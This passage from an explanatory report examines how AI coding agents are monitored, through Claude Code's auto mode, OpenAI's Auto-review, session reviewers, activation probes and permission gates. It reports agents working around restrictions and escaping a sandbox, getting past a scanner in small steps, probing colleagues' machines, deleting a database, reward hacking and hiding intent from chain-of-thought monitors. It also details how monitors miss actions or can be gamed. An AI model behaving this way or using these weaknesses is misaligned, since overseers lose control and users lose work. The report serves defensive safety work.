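Users can also state restrictions during a session. If a user writes "don't push", the monitor should block every push until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the reason for it has passed. But the restriction exists only as a message in the transcript, so it can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

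False alarms also depend on how the monitor is set up. By default, it trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the servers already linked to that project. An upload to the company's own storage therefore looks like a leak until someone adds a plain-language description of that storage to the trusted list.

### What the monitor doesn't read

Auto mode removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls, such as file contents and command output, before the monitor reads the session. Removing the prose prevents the agent from talking the monitor into approving an action, for instance by claiming that the user agreed to a deletion earlier. Most planted instructions can't reach the monitor either, because they arrive in the files and web pages that the agent reads. If the agent follows such instructions and proposes sending passwords to a stranger, the monitor can still reject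 the action because the user never asked for it. A separate scanner looks for planted instructions in tool results and warns the agent about them.

The disadvantage is that the monitor often can't tell where a detail came from. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The monitor can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it. The monitor also never sees the agent's list of remote branches, which might show that a colleague updated one of them yesterday.

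Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs but gives no figures for them. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier for the monitor to read and gives the agent fewer chances to influence how the monitor sees its actions. The monitor had the lowest miss rate when it saw only tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

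Since March, Anthropic has given the monitor some of the missing facts, but still not the agent's account of them. The monitor now reads the project's instruction file, where a team might write "never force-push". Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the monitor. Anthropic also added a check on whether an upload's destination is public or private, because code that a team routinely uploads to its private repository can be leaked by uploading it to a public one. When facts are still missing, the monitor blocks the action by default. For example, it blocks a command that would delete a whole folder if the folder is identified only by a variable whose value the monitor can't see. The agent then has to write out the real path and try again.

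When an agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the new session, so whatever the second agent does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts, while the monitor can still compare it with what the user wrote. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end.

OpenAI chose different inputs for its reviewer in Codex. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. Only the agent's hidden reasoning is withheld. This reviewer could notice that a colleague had updated a branch yesterday, but it is also exposed to whatever the agent or an attacker has written. We can't tell from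 the two companies' published results which choice is better, because the companies tested different models on different cases.

### Results for each stage

Anthropic's March results show how much the second stage changes. The false-alarm rates come from real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and the miss rates from real overeager actions and from artificial attempts to leak data:

| Test set | Cases | Error measured | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
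|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage 2's own error rate follows from these figures. If m₁ is the share of dangerous actions that stage 1 lets through, and m₂ is the share of flagged dangerous actions that stage 2 then releases, then:

overall miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

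Stage 2, the reasoning stage, is good at recognising false alarms and releases about 95% of the harmless actions that stage 1 flagged. But it also releases some actions that stage 1 was right to flag. If m₂ is the share of these correct alarms that stage 2 releases, then for overeager actions 0.17 = 0.066 + 0.934 × m₂, so m₂ is about 11%. For the artificial leaks it is about 4%.

In the earlier example of a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, stage 1 alone would miss about 7 dangerous actions and block about 85,000 harmless ones. Adding stage 2 raises the number missed to 17 but cuts the false alarms to about 4,000. Stage 1 would be hard to use alone, because users who keep getting interrupted tend to turn the check off. At its 8.5% false-alarm rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach auto mode's limit of 20 refusals in a session after about 235 reviewed actions, compared with about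 5,000 at the 0.4% rate of the two stages together.

#### How much 52 cases can tell

The 17% miss rate corresponds to 9 misses out of only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 9% to 30%. Stage 1 alone missed 6.6%, with an interval of about 2% to 17%. That rate works out to between three and four cases, so Anthropic probably averaged over repeated runs. Adding stage 2 can't lower the miss rate, but the estimated size of the increase depends on just five or six actions. Anthropic would need about 600 cases to estimate a 17% miss rate to within three percentage points.

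The figure for artificial leaks is much more precise, with an interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%. But these leaks are easier to judge, because hardly anyone asks an agent to send their secrets to a stranger, so consent is rarely in question.

#### The typical miss

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified an action such as a force-push or a deletion as dangerous, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the monitor took this as consent to a force-push. In other misses, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor took that as approval for the new one.

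This helps explain why reasoning made the monitor miss more. A model that must answer immediately and is told to block when in doubt will block a force-push, but one that reasons first can search the conversation for a reason to allow it. A long conversation usually contains something that resembles permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current rules, under which an approval must name the specific action and covers only that action, are meant to prevent both kinds of miss, though the monitor may not always follow them.

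### Two harder tests

Auto mode did much worse when outside researchers tested it on cases chosen to be difficult. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests of the kind that server administrators make every day. The user's goal was clear in each, but the request left open which items it covered, how far the effects could spread, or how risky the job was. The researchers then judged each of the 253 agent actions that changed something.

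Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, partly because edits to files in the project folder, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions, skip the monitor. This gap in coverage was widest in clean-up tasks, where the agent often lacked the usual command and edited the underlying files instead. Among the 160 actions the monitor did examine, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts on these tasks were no better than chance.

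Ji and colleagues say that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads are so different. They picked requests that leave the extent of the user's consent unclear, and Anthropic had already found that its monitor's mistakes tend to be on such requests. An agent's real miss rate will depend heavily on how often its users write requests like "Clean up old branches".

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a different weakness: a command's text may not reveal what the command does. Auto mode's monitor can judge a script that the agent wrote before running it, because writing it was a tool call, but the monitor can't see a script that was already in the project. The paper uses 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run one of the project's tools, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe version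 with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers used other companies' models as both agent and monitor, so this result is evidence about auto mode's design but only weak evidence about Anthropic's own monitor. In one task, the user asked for a routine database update, and the monitor approved the command, which also deleted three tables. That approval is hard to fault, since the command was exactly what the user had requested.

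Making the monitor stricter doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues' own monitor, when it had only the conversation to go on, reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Their solution, called Caper, is to run the command first and judge it afterwards:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment and cuts off its network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted.
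3. The monitor reads a short report of these effects, together with the user's request and the conversation.
4. If the monitor approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

With this evidence, harm fell to 7.8% and the monitor blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. In the database task, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the monitor blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part the user needed.

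The most direct comparison replaced auto mode's monitor with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the models the same. Harm on the hidden-damage tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks that includes planted instructions and risky requests, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The hidden-damage tasks are built around what Caper can detect, so the smaller gain on SABER is a useful check on the first result. Caper added about half a second to each approved command. Its main limitation is that it can undo changes only inside the saved environment. For example, an attempt to delete a branch on a remote server would have to fail in the trial run, and the monitor would have to judge the attempt.

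### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review has less to judge, because it examines an action only when the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox. In the illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions mentioned earlier, Trębacz and colleagues also show what followed each denial:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
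| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, only three of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox interrupted someone, whereas all of them would have under manual approval. This is consistent with OpenAI's estimate that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often.

In a sample of internal work from March 2026, OpenAI found that the reviewer, a GPT-5.4 model set to low reasoning, approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% are false alarms only if the users were right. Some users probably approved requests without much thought, so a few of the reviewer's denials may have been correct.

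The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. Auto mode missed 17%, but this doesn't show that OpenAI has the better monitor, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions. On synthetic leaks, Anthropic's monitor missed only 5.7%. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's internal traffic. They don't give the number of cases, so readers can't work out a confidence interval for the 90.3% as they can for Anthropic's 17%.

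The 90.3% also applies only to actions that reach the reviewer. Wu and colleagues didn't test Auto-review, but they note that most of the harm in their tasks happens inside the project folder, where Codex in its default sandbox wouldn't ask for a review. The sandbox limits how far that harm can spread but doesn't protect the work in the folder.

OpenAI's testers could in some cases mislead Auto-review's reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review also isn't meant to catch a scheming model. To catch one, they recommend other monitoring, including of the agent's reasoning.

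### After a refusal

Both products send a refusal back to the agent and let it continue. In Claude Code, the refusal comes with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Codex tells its agent to continue only with a "materially safer alternative", or to stop and ask the user. At OpenAI, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials.

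A monitor can refuse actions without catching anything dangerous. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the monitor "is doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that number. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.996²⁶). To learn whether the monitor was useful, Gusto would have to check how many of the refused actions were dangerous.

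#### Why the number of refusals has a limit

An agent that can keep trying may eventually get past the monitor, so Claude Code and Codex both stop it after three refusals in a row. Both also limit refusals that aren't consecutive. The limit is 20 per session for Claude Code. For Codex, it is 10 in the last 50 reviews while the agent is working on one user message.

The earlier estimate, that a monitor with a 17% miss rate has a 43% chance of passing at least one of three attempts, assumed that the attempts were independent. They aren't, because the same model reads nearly the same transcript and a similar command each time. At the extreme, a monitor might always miss the same 17% of actions and always catch the rest. The chance of getting an action through would then stay at 17% however often the agent repeated it.

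The chance can also be higher than 43%, because the explanation that helps a well-behaved agent find a safer route also shows an agent that keeps trying what triggered the block. OpenAI watches for agents that try to game the reviewer, and says this is why it stops after repeated denials. Claude Code now explains less than it did in March, and in most sessions gives the agent only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration".

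What happens when an agent reaches the limit matters as much as how high the limit is. With a user present, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking for permission. Codex ends the agent's current turn. In March, Claude Code shut down unattended runs that reached the limit, since there was nobody to ask. According to the current documentation, it now blocks the refused action but lets the agent keep working, so the limit no longer caps the number of attempts in unattended runs. This affects only developers who choose auto mode for those runs, because they now start in Manual mode, where Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it to be approved. Developers who do choose auto mode would be wise to add their own limit.

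A monitor can also fail to return a verdict. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a refusal. Codex reports a timeout separately and tells the agent that the timeout doesn't mean the action was unsafe.

### Changes by December 2026

Auto mode has changed since Anthropic measured it. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for business teams. In August it became the default for individual and team subscribers, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that, as of 12 November, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan. The default monitor has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5.

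Anthropic has since added many blocks, including one on deleting anything that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, which would cover the branch deletion. It has also relaxed some rules. In March the monitor blocked changes sent straight to a project's main branch. It now allows them by default but still checks their content. The August article reports that auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands in a comparison with human approvers, but it gives no new figure for real overeager actions, so the 17% figure still describes an older model applying older rules. The newer version may well be better on those actions, but the 89% isn't strong evidence of that, because clearly dangerous commands are easier to judge than ones the user might have wanted.

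Auto-review has changed too. A release note of 5 August, quoted in *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026), announced "safer automatic-review defaults for cyber-capable models", meaning models with advanced hacking skills. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists further changes to the reviewer's code as late as 18 November. The 90.3% figure dates from April, before any of these changes. Unlike auto mode, Auto-review is still opt-in, at least in the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, directs users of the app to enable it in the settings and recommends starting with human approval for most tasks.

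## Monitors that review a session's reasoning and internal activity

A blocking monitor has to be quick because the agent is waiting, and it has to judge each action without evidence from later ones. A session reviewer works after the actions have run. It can connect a command with something the agent did two hours earlier and spend minutes on a doubtful case, but the harm may already be done by then.

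### Why the whole session matters

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. When it ran into the limits of its sandbox, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user.

One of its tasks was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions tell entrants to submit on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its entry. A monitor that saw only the upload could have mistaken it for a normal submission, because the evidence that it wasn't comes from earlier in the session, in the instruction to use only Slack and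 the hour of attempts to get out of the sandbox.

In another session, the model tried to fetch other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, but the model got past it in a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI concluded that a monitor needs to check what outcome a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed.

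Waiting until a session ends to review it can delay a warning by hours. If an agent deletes a team's branches five minutes into a three-hour session and the review arrives 30 minutes after the session ends, the owners learn of the deletion almost three and a half hours after it happened. That may be soon enough to recover the branches or change a leaked password, but it doesn't help once other people have used what the agent released. For example, OpenAI quickly closed its model's contest entry, but several participants had already built the method into their own submissions.

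A review that comes too late to stop an incident can still help prevent similar ones. In one of OpenAI's coding sessions, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before switching to an approach that respected the restriction. Reviewers traced the behaviour partly to OpenAI's standing instructions to the agent, which had encouraged it. OpenAI rewrote the instructions, and similar incidents became less frequent, though they didn't stop.

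### OpenAI's reviewer in March 2026

That case came from a monitoring system that OpenAI had been running on its internal coding agents for five months by March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the version in use that month ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model. It read the whole session, including the messages, the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and their outputs. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of completion, gave suspicious ones a category and a severity level, and alerted the people who investigate them. OpenAI also ran other monitors, including older models, over the same sessions, which gives some protection if a model is bad at monitoring agents that share its weights.

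OpenAI's session reviewer reads all of the agent's prose, which Anthropic withholds from auto mode's monitor. An agent's account of what it is doing may be the best evidence of why it is doing it, but reading it still exposes the reviewer to persuasion by the agent.

OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and missed less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day, few enough for people to read closely. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The misconduct it found was mostly overeagerness, with agents too willing to work around restrictions to reach the user's goal, especially when the wording of the request encouraged it.

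It is hard to know how reassuring those counts are, because OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses on open-ended traffic. If there were 20 million sessions, 1,000 alerts would be one in 20,000. Zhang's search of real coding sessions found flagrant misconduct at rates of up to 0.1% even in the better-behaved traffic, which would be up to 20,000 of those 20 million sessions. OpenAI's agents may behave much better than that, its threshold for "moderate" may be higher than the one Zhang's judges used, or the monitor may miss most misconduct.

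Two other results favour the monitor, but neither is strong evidence. It flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but conduct that a busy programmer notices is probably easy for a monitor to catch too. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code, but OpenAI points out that this test is easier for the monitor than real deployment.

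### Pausing a session in progress

The long-running model's sessions could last for days or weeks, so a review after the end would have come too late. OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that checks the session as it grows for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to let the agent continue. It falls between a blocking monitor and a session reviewer, because some actions have already run by the time it pauses the session, but it can still prevent the rest.

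OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. The replays were imperfect because the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehavior.

The "low severity" label also deserves some caution. In one missed case, the agent issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. In another, the agent looked through other running machines for no good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. The outcomes were mild, but a monitor that misses failed attempts like these may also miss successful ones.

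OpenAI restored limited access after the test, and by late July it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still reducing the number of unnecessary pauses.

### Several layers instead of one reviewer

By autumn OpenAI had a more elaborate system for its internal traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four automated layers, with people at the end:

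| Layer | Checker |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A model-based reviewer |
| 2 | An investigative agent |
| 3 | Automated investigation |
| Final step | Human response |

It makes sense to begin with probes because they need almost no computing to run, while a large model that reads every word of every session needs a lot. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it uses during development. The number of transcripts to review can also be very large. A recent Anthropic investigation into security incidents involved 481 million. If a first layer sent one in twenty of those to a second, the second would still have about 24 million to read, so it makes sense to have more than two layers.

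The later layers can also do things the earlier ones can't. For example, an investigative agent has tools, so in principle it can look up a fact missing from the transcript, such as who owned a deleted branch, before anyone alerts an engineer.

#### Why some unflagged sessions should go up too

As with auto mode's two stages, the later layers can't catch a session that the first one let through. If each of three layers catches 90% of the bad sessions that reach it, the chain catches only about 73%. People who judge the system by the cases that reach them will see the false alarms but none of the misses.

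A developer can find misconduct that the probes miss by also sending the reviewer a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose the probes leave 9.5 million sessions unflagged and the developer sends 1% of them, or 95,000, to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds five cases of misconduct, the probes have probably missed about 500 in all. The developer can also use each case as a labelled example to improve the probes. An agent that had learned to keep its probe scores low could still turn up in the sample.

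If the reviewer finds no misconduct in a sample of 95,000 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 95,000 (at 95% confidence), or around 300 bad sessions among the 9.5 million. This estimate covers only misconduct that the reviewer recognises. For rare and serious misconduct, a developer therefore needs cases that it knows to be bad. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the system), as well as audits of current traffic.

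These monitors only help in sessions where they are running. OpenAI concludes in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that its production guardrails would have detected the incident, but the agents were running in an evaluation with certain safeguards turned off.

### How an activation probe works

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which it updates as the text passes through the model. The list at a given point is the model's internal state, h. The simplest probe turns h into a single score:

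score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h. The probe computes w·h by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding the results. The constant b shifts the score up or down. If the score is above a threshold, the probe raises a flag.

A developer builds one in four steps:

1. Collect examples of the conduct to detect, along with similar examples of acceptable conduct, and label them.
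2. Run all of them through the agent's model and record the internal states.
3. Find values of w and b that give the bad examples high scores and the others low ones.
4. Set the threshold, using ordinary traffic.

A simple method for the third step is to subtract the average state of the good examples from the average state of the bad ones. Suppose h has only two numbers, and states average (3, 1) during cheating and (1, 1) during honest work. The difference gives w = (2, 0), and setting b = −4 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. A new state of (2.8, 5) scores 2 × 2.8 + 0 × 5 − 4 = 1.6, which is on the cheating side. The second number has no effect because its average was the same in both groups. The arithmetic is the same for real states, which have thousands of numbers.

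The threshold usually depends on how many sessions the next layer can review. If the reviewer can read 5% of sessions, the developer sets the threshold so that 5% of ordinary sessions exceed it, then measures how many known bad sessions also exceed it.

All of this takes little extra computation because the agent's model has already computed h. A probe on a state of 10,000 numbers adds 10,000 multiplications per token to the billions a large model performs. But the probe needs access to those numbers. Developers can use one on their own models, as can anyone who runs a model with public weights. A company that reaches its agent's model only through another firm's interface generally can't.

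### What probes achieved in production

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a paper in January 2026 on making probes good enough for real traffic. Both settled on using a probe to screen everything and a larger model to examine what the probe flags.

The papers deal with misuse, in which a user tries to get forbidden help from a model, rather than with an agent's own misconduct. But both companies had to solve a problem with long texts that also matters for agents. A probe produces a score for every token, and these scores have to be combined. Averaging them works on short texts, but in a long text it can hide a few incriminating tokens. If 30 tokens in a 30,000-token text are incriminating and score 10 each, while all the others score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless text.

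Google DeepMind found that a standard probe of this kind, trained on short texts, missed 99% of attacks in long ones. A version that gave some tokens more weight than others missed 88%. DeepMind's best design averages the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so one bad passage is enough to raise a flag however much harmless text surrounds it. This design missed 3% without being trained on long texts, which would have cost 22 times as much. Anthropic's probe also uses a sliding window, of 16 tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't set off an alarm.

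| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Text the system judges | The request and the answer together | The request only |
| Share of traffic sent to the larger model | About 5.5% | 8% |
| Cost | One-fortieth of the computing that Anthropic's full classifier needed | For the probe alone, less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of Gemini 2.5 Flash |
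| False alarms | Refused 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% | The two-step system made fewer errors overall than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
| Detection | Testers found a serious weakness about once in 200,000 attempts | The best probe missed 3% of attacks in long texts |

Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of requests refused, about one in 2,000. Because nearly all of the traffic is harmless, this is close to the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours on its systems without finding an attack that worked on questions in general. In Google DeepMind's tests, however, known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every defence it tried, perhaps because requests for help with hacking are harder to tell from legitimate security work.

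Anthropic also found that combining the probe with a separate text classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, because the two made somewhat different errors. A second checker helps more when its errors overlap less with the first's. Two checkers that each miss 20% of cases will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but if they always fail on the same cases, they will both miss 20%, which is no better than using one.

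Neither company's figures apply to a misaligned agent. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent is dangerous whoever sends it, so a probe can catch many such requests by recognising the subject. But deleting a branch is dangerous only if the user didn't want it deleted, and if the agent believes it has permission, its internal state may look the same whether or not it does. A probe for misconduct can therefore work only if the model's internal activity represents that it is doing something wrong.

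### Probes for an agent's own cheating

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) provides some evidence that models internally represent when they are reward hacking. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing what the developer wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire sells tools for interpreting models' internal states, so it has an interest in the result.

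The researchers wrote simple artificial examples of code and used the subtraction method described above to find a direction in the model's internal states that accompanies cheating. This direction might reflect something trivial, such as the word "test" appearing more often in the cheating examples. To check, they looked for the ordinary internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples on the surface, which suggests that the direction tracks something like the general idea of gaming a measure.

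Goodfire reports that its probes caught cheating that chain-of-thought monitors had missed, and that the probes worked on cases well outside the data used to build them. Probes are therefore a useful addition to a session reviewer, since they can flag sessions in which the agent wrote nothing suspicious.

The setting was favourable, though, because high precision is easy to achieve when misconduct is common. Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests of agents. It defines reward hacking broadly, including copying a solution from memory when the instructions ask the model to solve the problem itself. If half of the runs are bad, about 99% of the flags from a hypothetical probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct, but that share falls below 1% if only one session in 10,000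 is bad. The same probe could be an excellent monitor for training runs but only a first filter for agents in daily use, the role OpenAI gives its layer 0.

### When written reasoning is good evidence

Unlike a probe's score, written reasoning sometimes explains what the model is doing. When OpenAI's long-running model got around the scanner, it wrote plainly that it was doing so, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A reviewer who can read that text hardly needs to interpret the commands.

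How far a reviewer can rely on an agent's written reasoning depends first on whether the agent needed to write it. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so it can't easily leave them out. Planning a way through several layers of security probably requires such notes. But a model can decide to delete some branches without writing any reasoning, and whatever it does write may leave out the real cause of the decision.

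An agent's reasoning can still reveal ordinary failures, even though a single careless command takes little planning. An overeager agent has no reason to conceal anything, so it may well write "the user probably means the remote ones too", which is the evidence a reviewer needs. Reviewing the reasoning is less useful when the agent has something to hide and the task is easy enough to do without writing out the steps.

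#### What happens when training punishes bad thoughts

The other condition is that training hasn't taught the model to make its reasoning look good. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reported that a language model could catch other models exploiting loopholes by reading their chains of thought. Penalising the "bad thoughts" during training didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and the models learned to hide their intent.

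The incentives make this unsurprising. Suppose cheating on a task earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, and the developer deducts 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Cheating openly now earns less than an honest attempt, but cheating without mentioning it still earns the full point. If the model ever does this by chance, training will reinforce it. The model will then continue to cheat, and the monitor will no longer detect it.

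For this reason OpenAI tries not to grade its models' chains of thought in reinforcement learning, but it has disclosed that it accidentally did so for some models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misconduct from the reasoning), though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough grading of this kind would reduce monitorability.

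Developers can also apply this pressure indirectly. A developer that repeatedly retrains an agent and keeps the version that sets off the fewest alerts may be selecting for good behaviour or for reasoning that reveals less, and it can't tell which from the alert count. It is safer to use the alerts to fix what prompted the misconduct, as OpenAI did with its agents' instructions. Goodfire suggests a similar approach for training, where an alert can lead developers to a broken or impossible task that invites cheating.

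#### Can models control what they write?

A model could also hide its intentions on purpose, without being trained to, if it could control its own reasoning well enough. In early 2026, models mostly seemed unable to do this. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first model for which OpenAI published a "controllability" score, a measure of how well a model can deliberately steer its chain of thought. A low score is better for monitoring. In the study that accompanied the score, reasoning models almost universally failed to steer their chains of thought.

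That result covers only deliberate concealment. A model that can't keep a thought out of its reasoning on purpose may still leave it out because the task doesn't require writing it down. So a reviewer can miss a good deal even when controllability is low.

The outlook for chain-of-thought monitoring had worsened by September. Goodfire wrote that newer models appeared to be better at controlling their chains of thought, citing OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. Goodfire added that models in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which would threaten any reviewer that relies on those transcripts. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming steadily less effective. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls Astra's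 lack of monitorability alarming. Pachocki's view carries more weight than an outside critic's would, because OpenAI has invested heavily in this kind of monitoring and would presumably prefer it to work.

Another worry that month was about how new models are built. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. He recalled a 2025 paper by a large group of researchers, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose subtitle calls such monitorability "a new and fragile opportunity". Mowshowitz thought the leak had briefly made the situation look even worse than it was, and Pachocki had written partly to correct that impression. Neither of them disputes that models are coming to reveal less of their thinking.

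OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident includes more chain-of-thought monitoring, which is sensible for models whose reasoning is still informative. A developer can measure how much a reviewer depends on that reasoning by running the reviewer twice on the same known incidents, once with the reasoning removed. If recall hardly changes, the reviewer was working mainly from the actions, and a successor model with less readable reasoning would reduce its recall only slightly. If recall drops sharply, the developer should repeat the test for each new model before trusting the reviewer with it.

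Activation probes don't depend on what the agent writes, so they are the obvious fallback, but they could also become unreliable if developers train against them. A model that loses reward whenever a probe fires might stop cheating, or it might learn to represent cheating in a form the probe doesn't detect. The January papers didn't examine this because they studied misuse by users, who don't train the model.

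## Fixed rules, permissions and sandboxes

A fixed rule doesn't depend on an agent's reasoning or its model's internal activity, so training can't teach the agent to fool it. But the agent can still do harm with actions the rule permits.

A fixed rule also differs from an instruction. The model may misread a line in the agent's prompt such as "never delete production data", or treat it as not applying. A permission is a setting in ordinary software, which blocks a forbidden action regardless of the model's output. In April 2026 an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, deleted a company's production database, the live copy that a business runs on. Read-only access would have blocked the deletion, whatever instructions the agent had.

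Permissions still have to be set correctly, and the agent may be the one setting them. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode's monitor caught the mismatch.

### One policy and three emails

A rule-based gate sits between the agent and its tools. For each action, it checks the tool's name, the arguments (details such as the recipient of an email) and sometimes the session state (facts the gate has recorded so far in the session). It then allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval. In the small policy below, for an office email agent, the gate applies the first rule that matches.

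| Rule | Tool | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete email | Always | Refuse |
| 2 | Send email | The agent has opened a payroll file in this session | Refuse |
| 3 | Send email | Any recipient is outside the company | Ask |
| 4 | Send email | Every recipient is inside the company | Allow |
| 5 | Read email, read file | Always | Allow |
| 6 | Any other tool | Always | Refuse |

Suppose the user writes "Send Sam the draft budget". The agent might do any of these:

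- It addresses the email to Sam's personal account. Rule 3 applies, and the gate asks the user.
- It opens a payroll file to check a figure, then emails the budget to Sam's work address. Rule 2 refuses the email, even if it contains nothing from the payroll file.
- It sends the budget to the all-staff mailing list. Every recipient works for the company, so rule 4 allows it, and the whole company receives a draft meant for one person.

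A rule that blocks email to the all-staff list would stop an agent from writing to everyone by mistake, but not from emailing the wrong Sam. It would also block the email when the user did want to write to everyone. The gate can check the recipient's address, but it can't determine whom the user meant.

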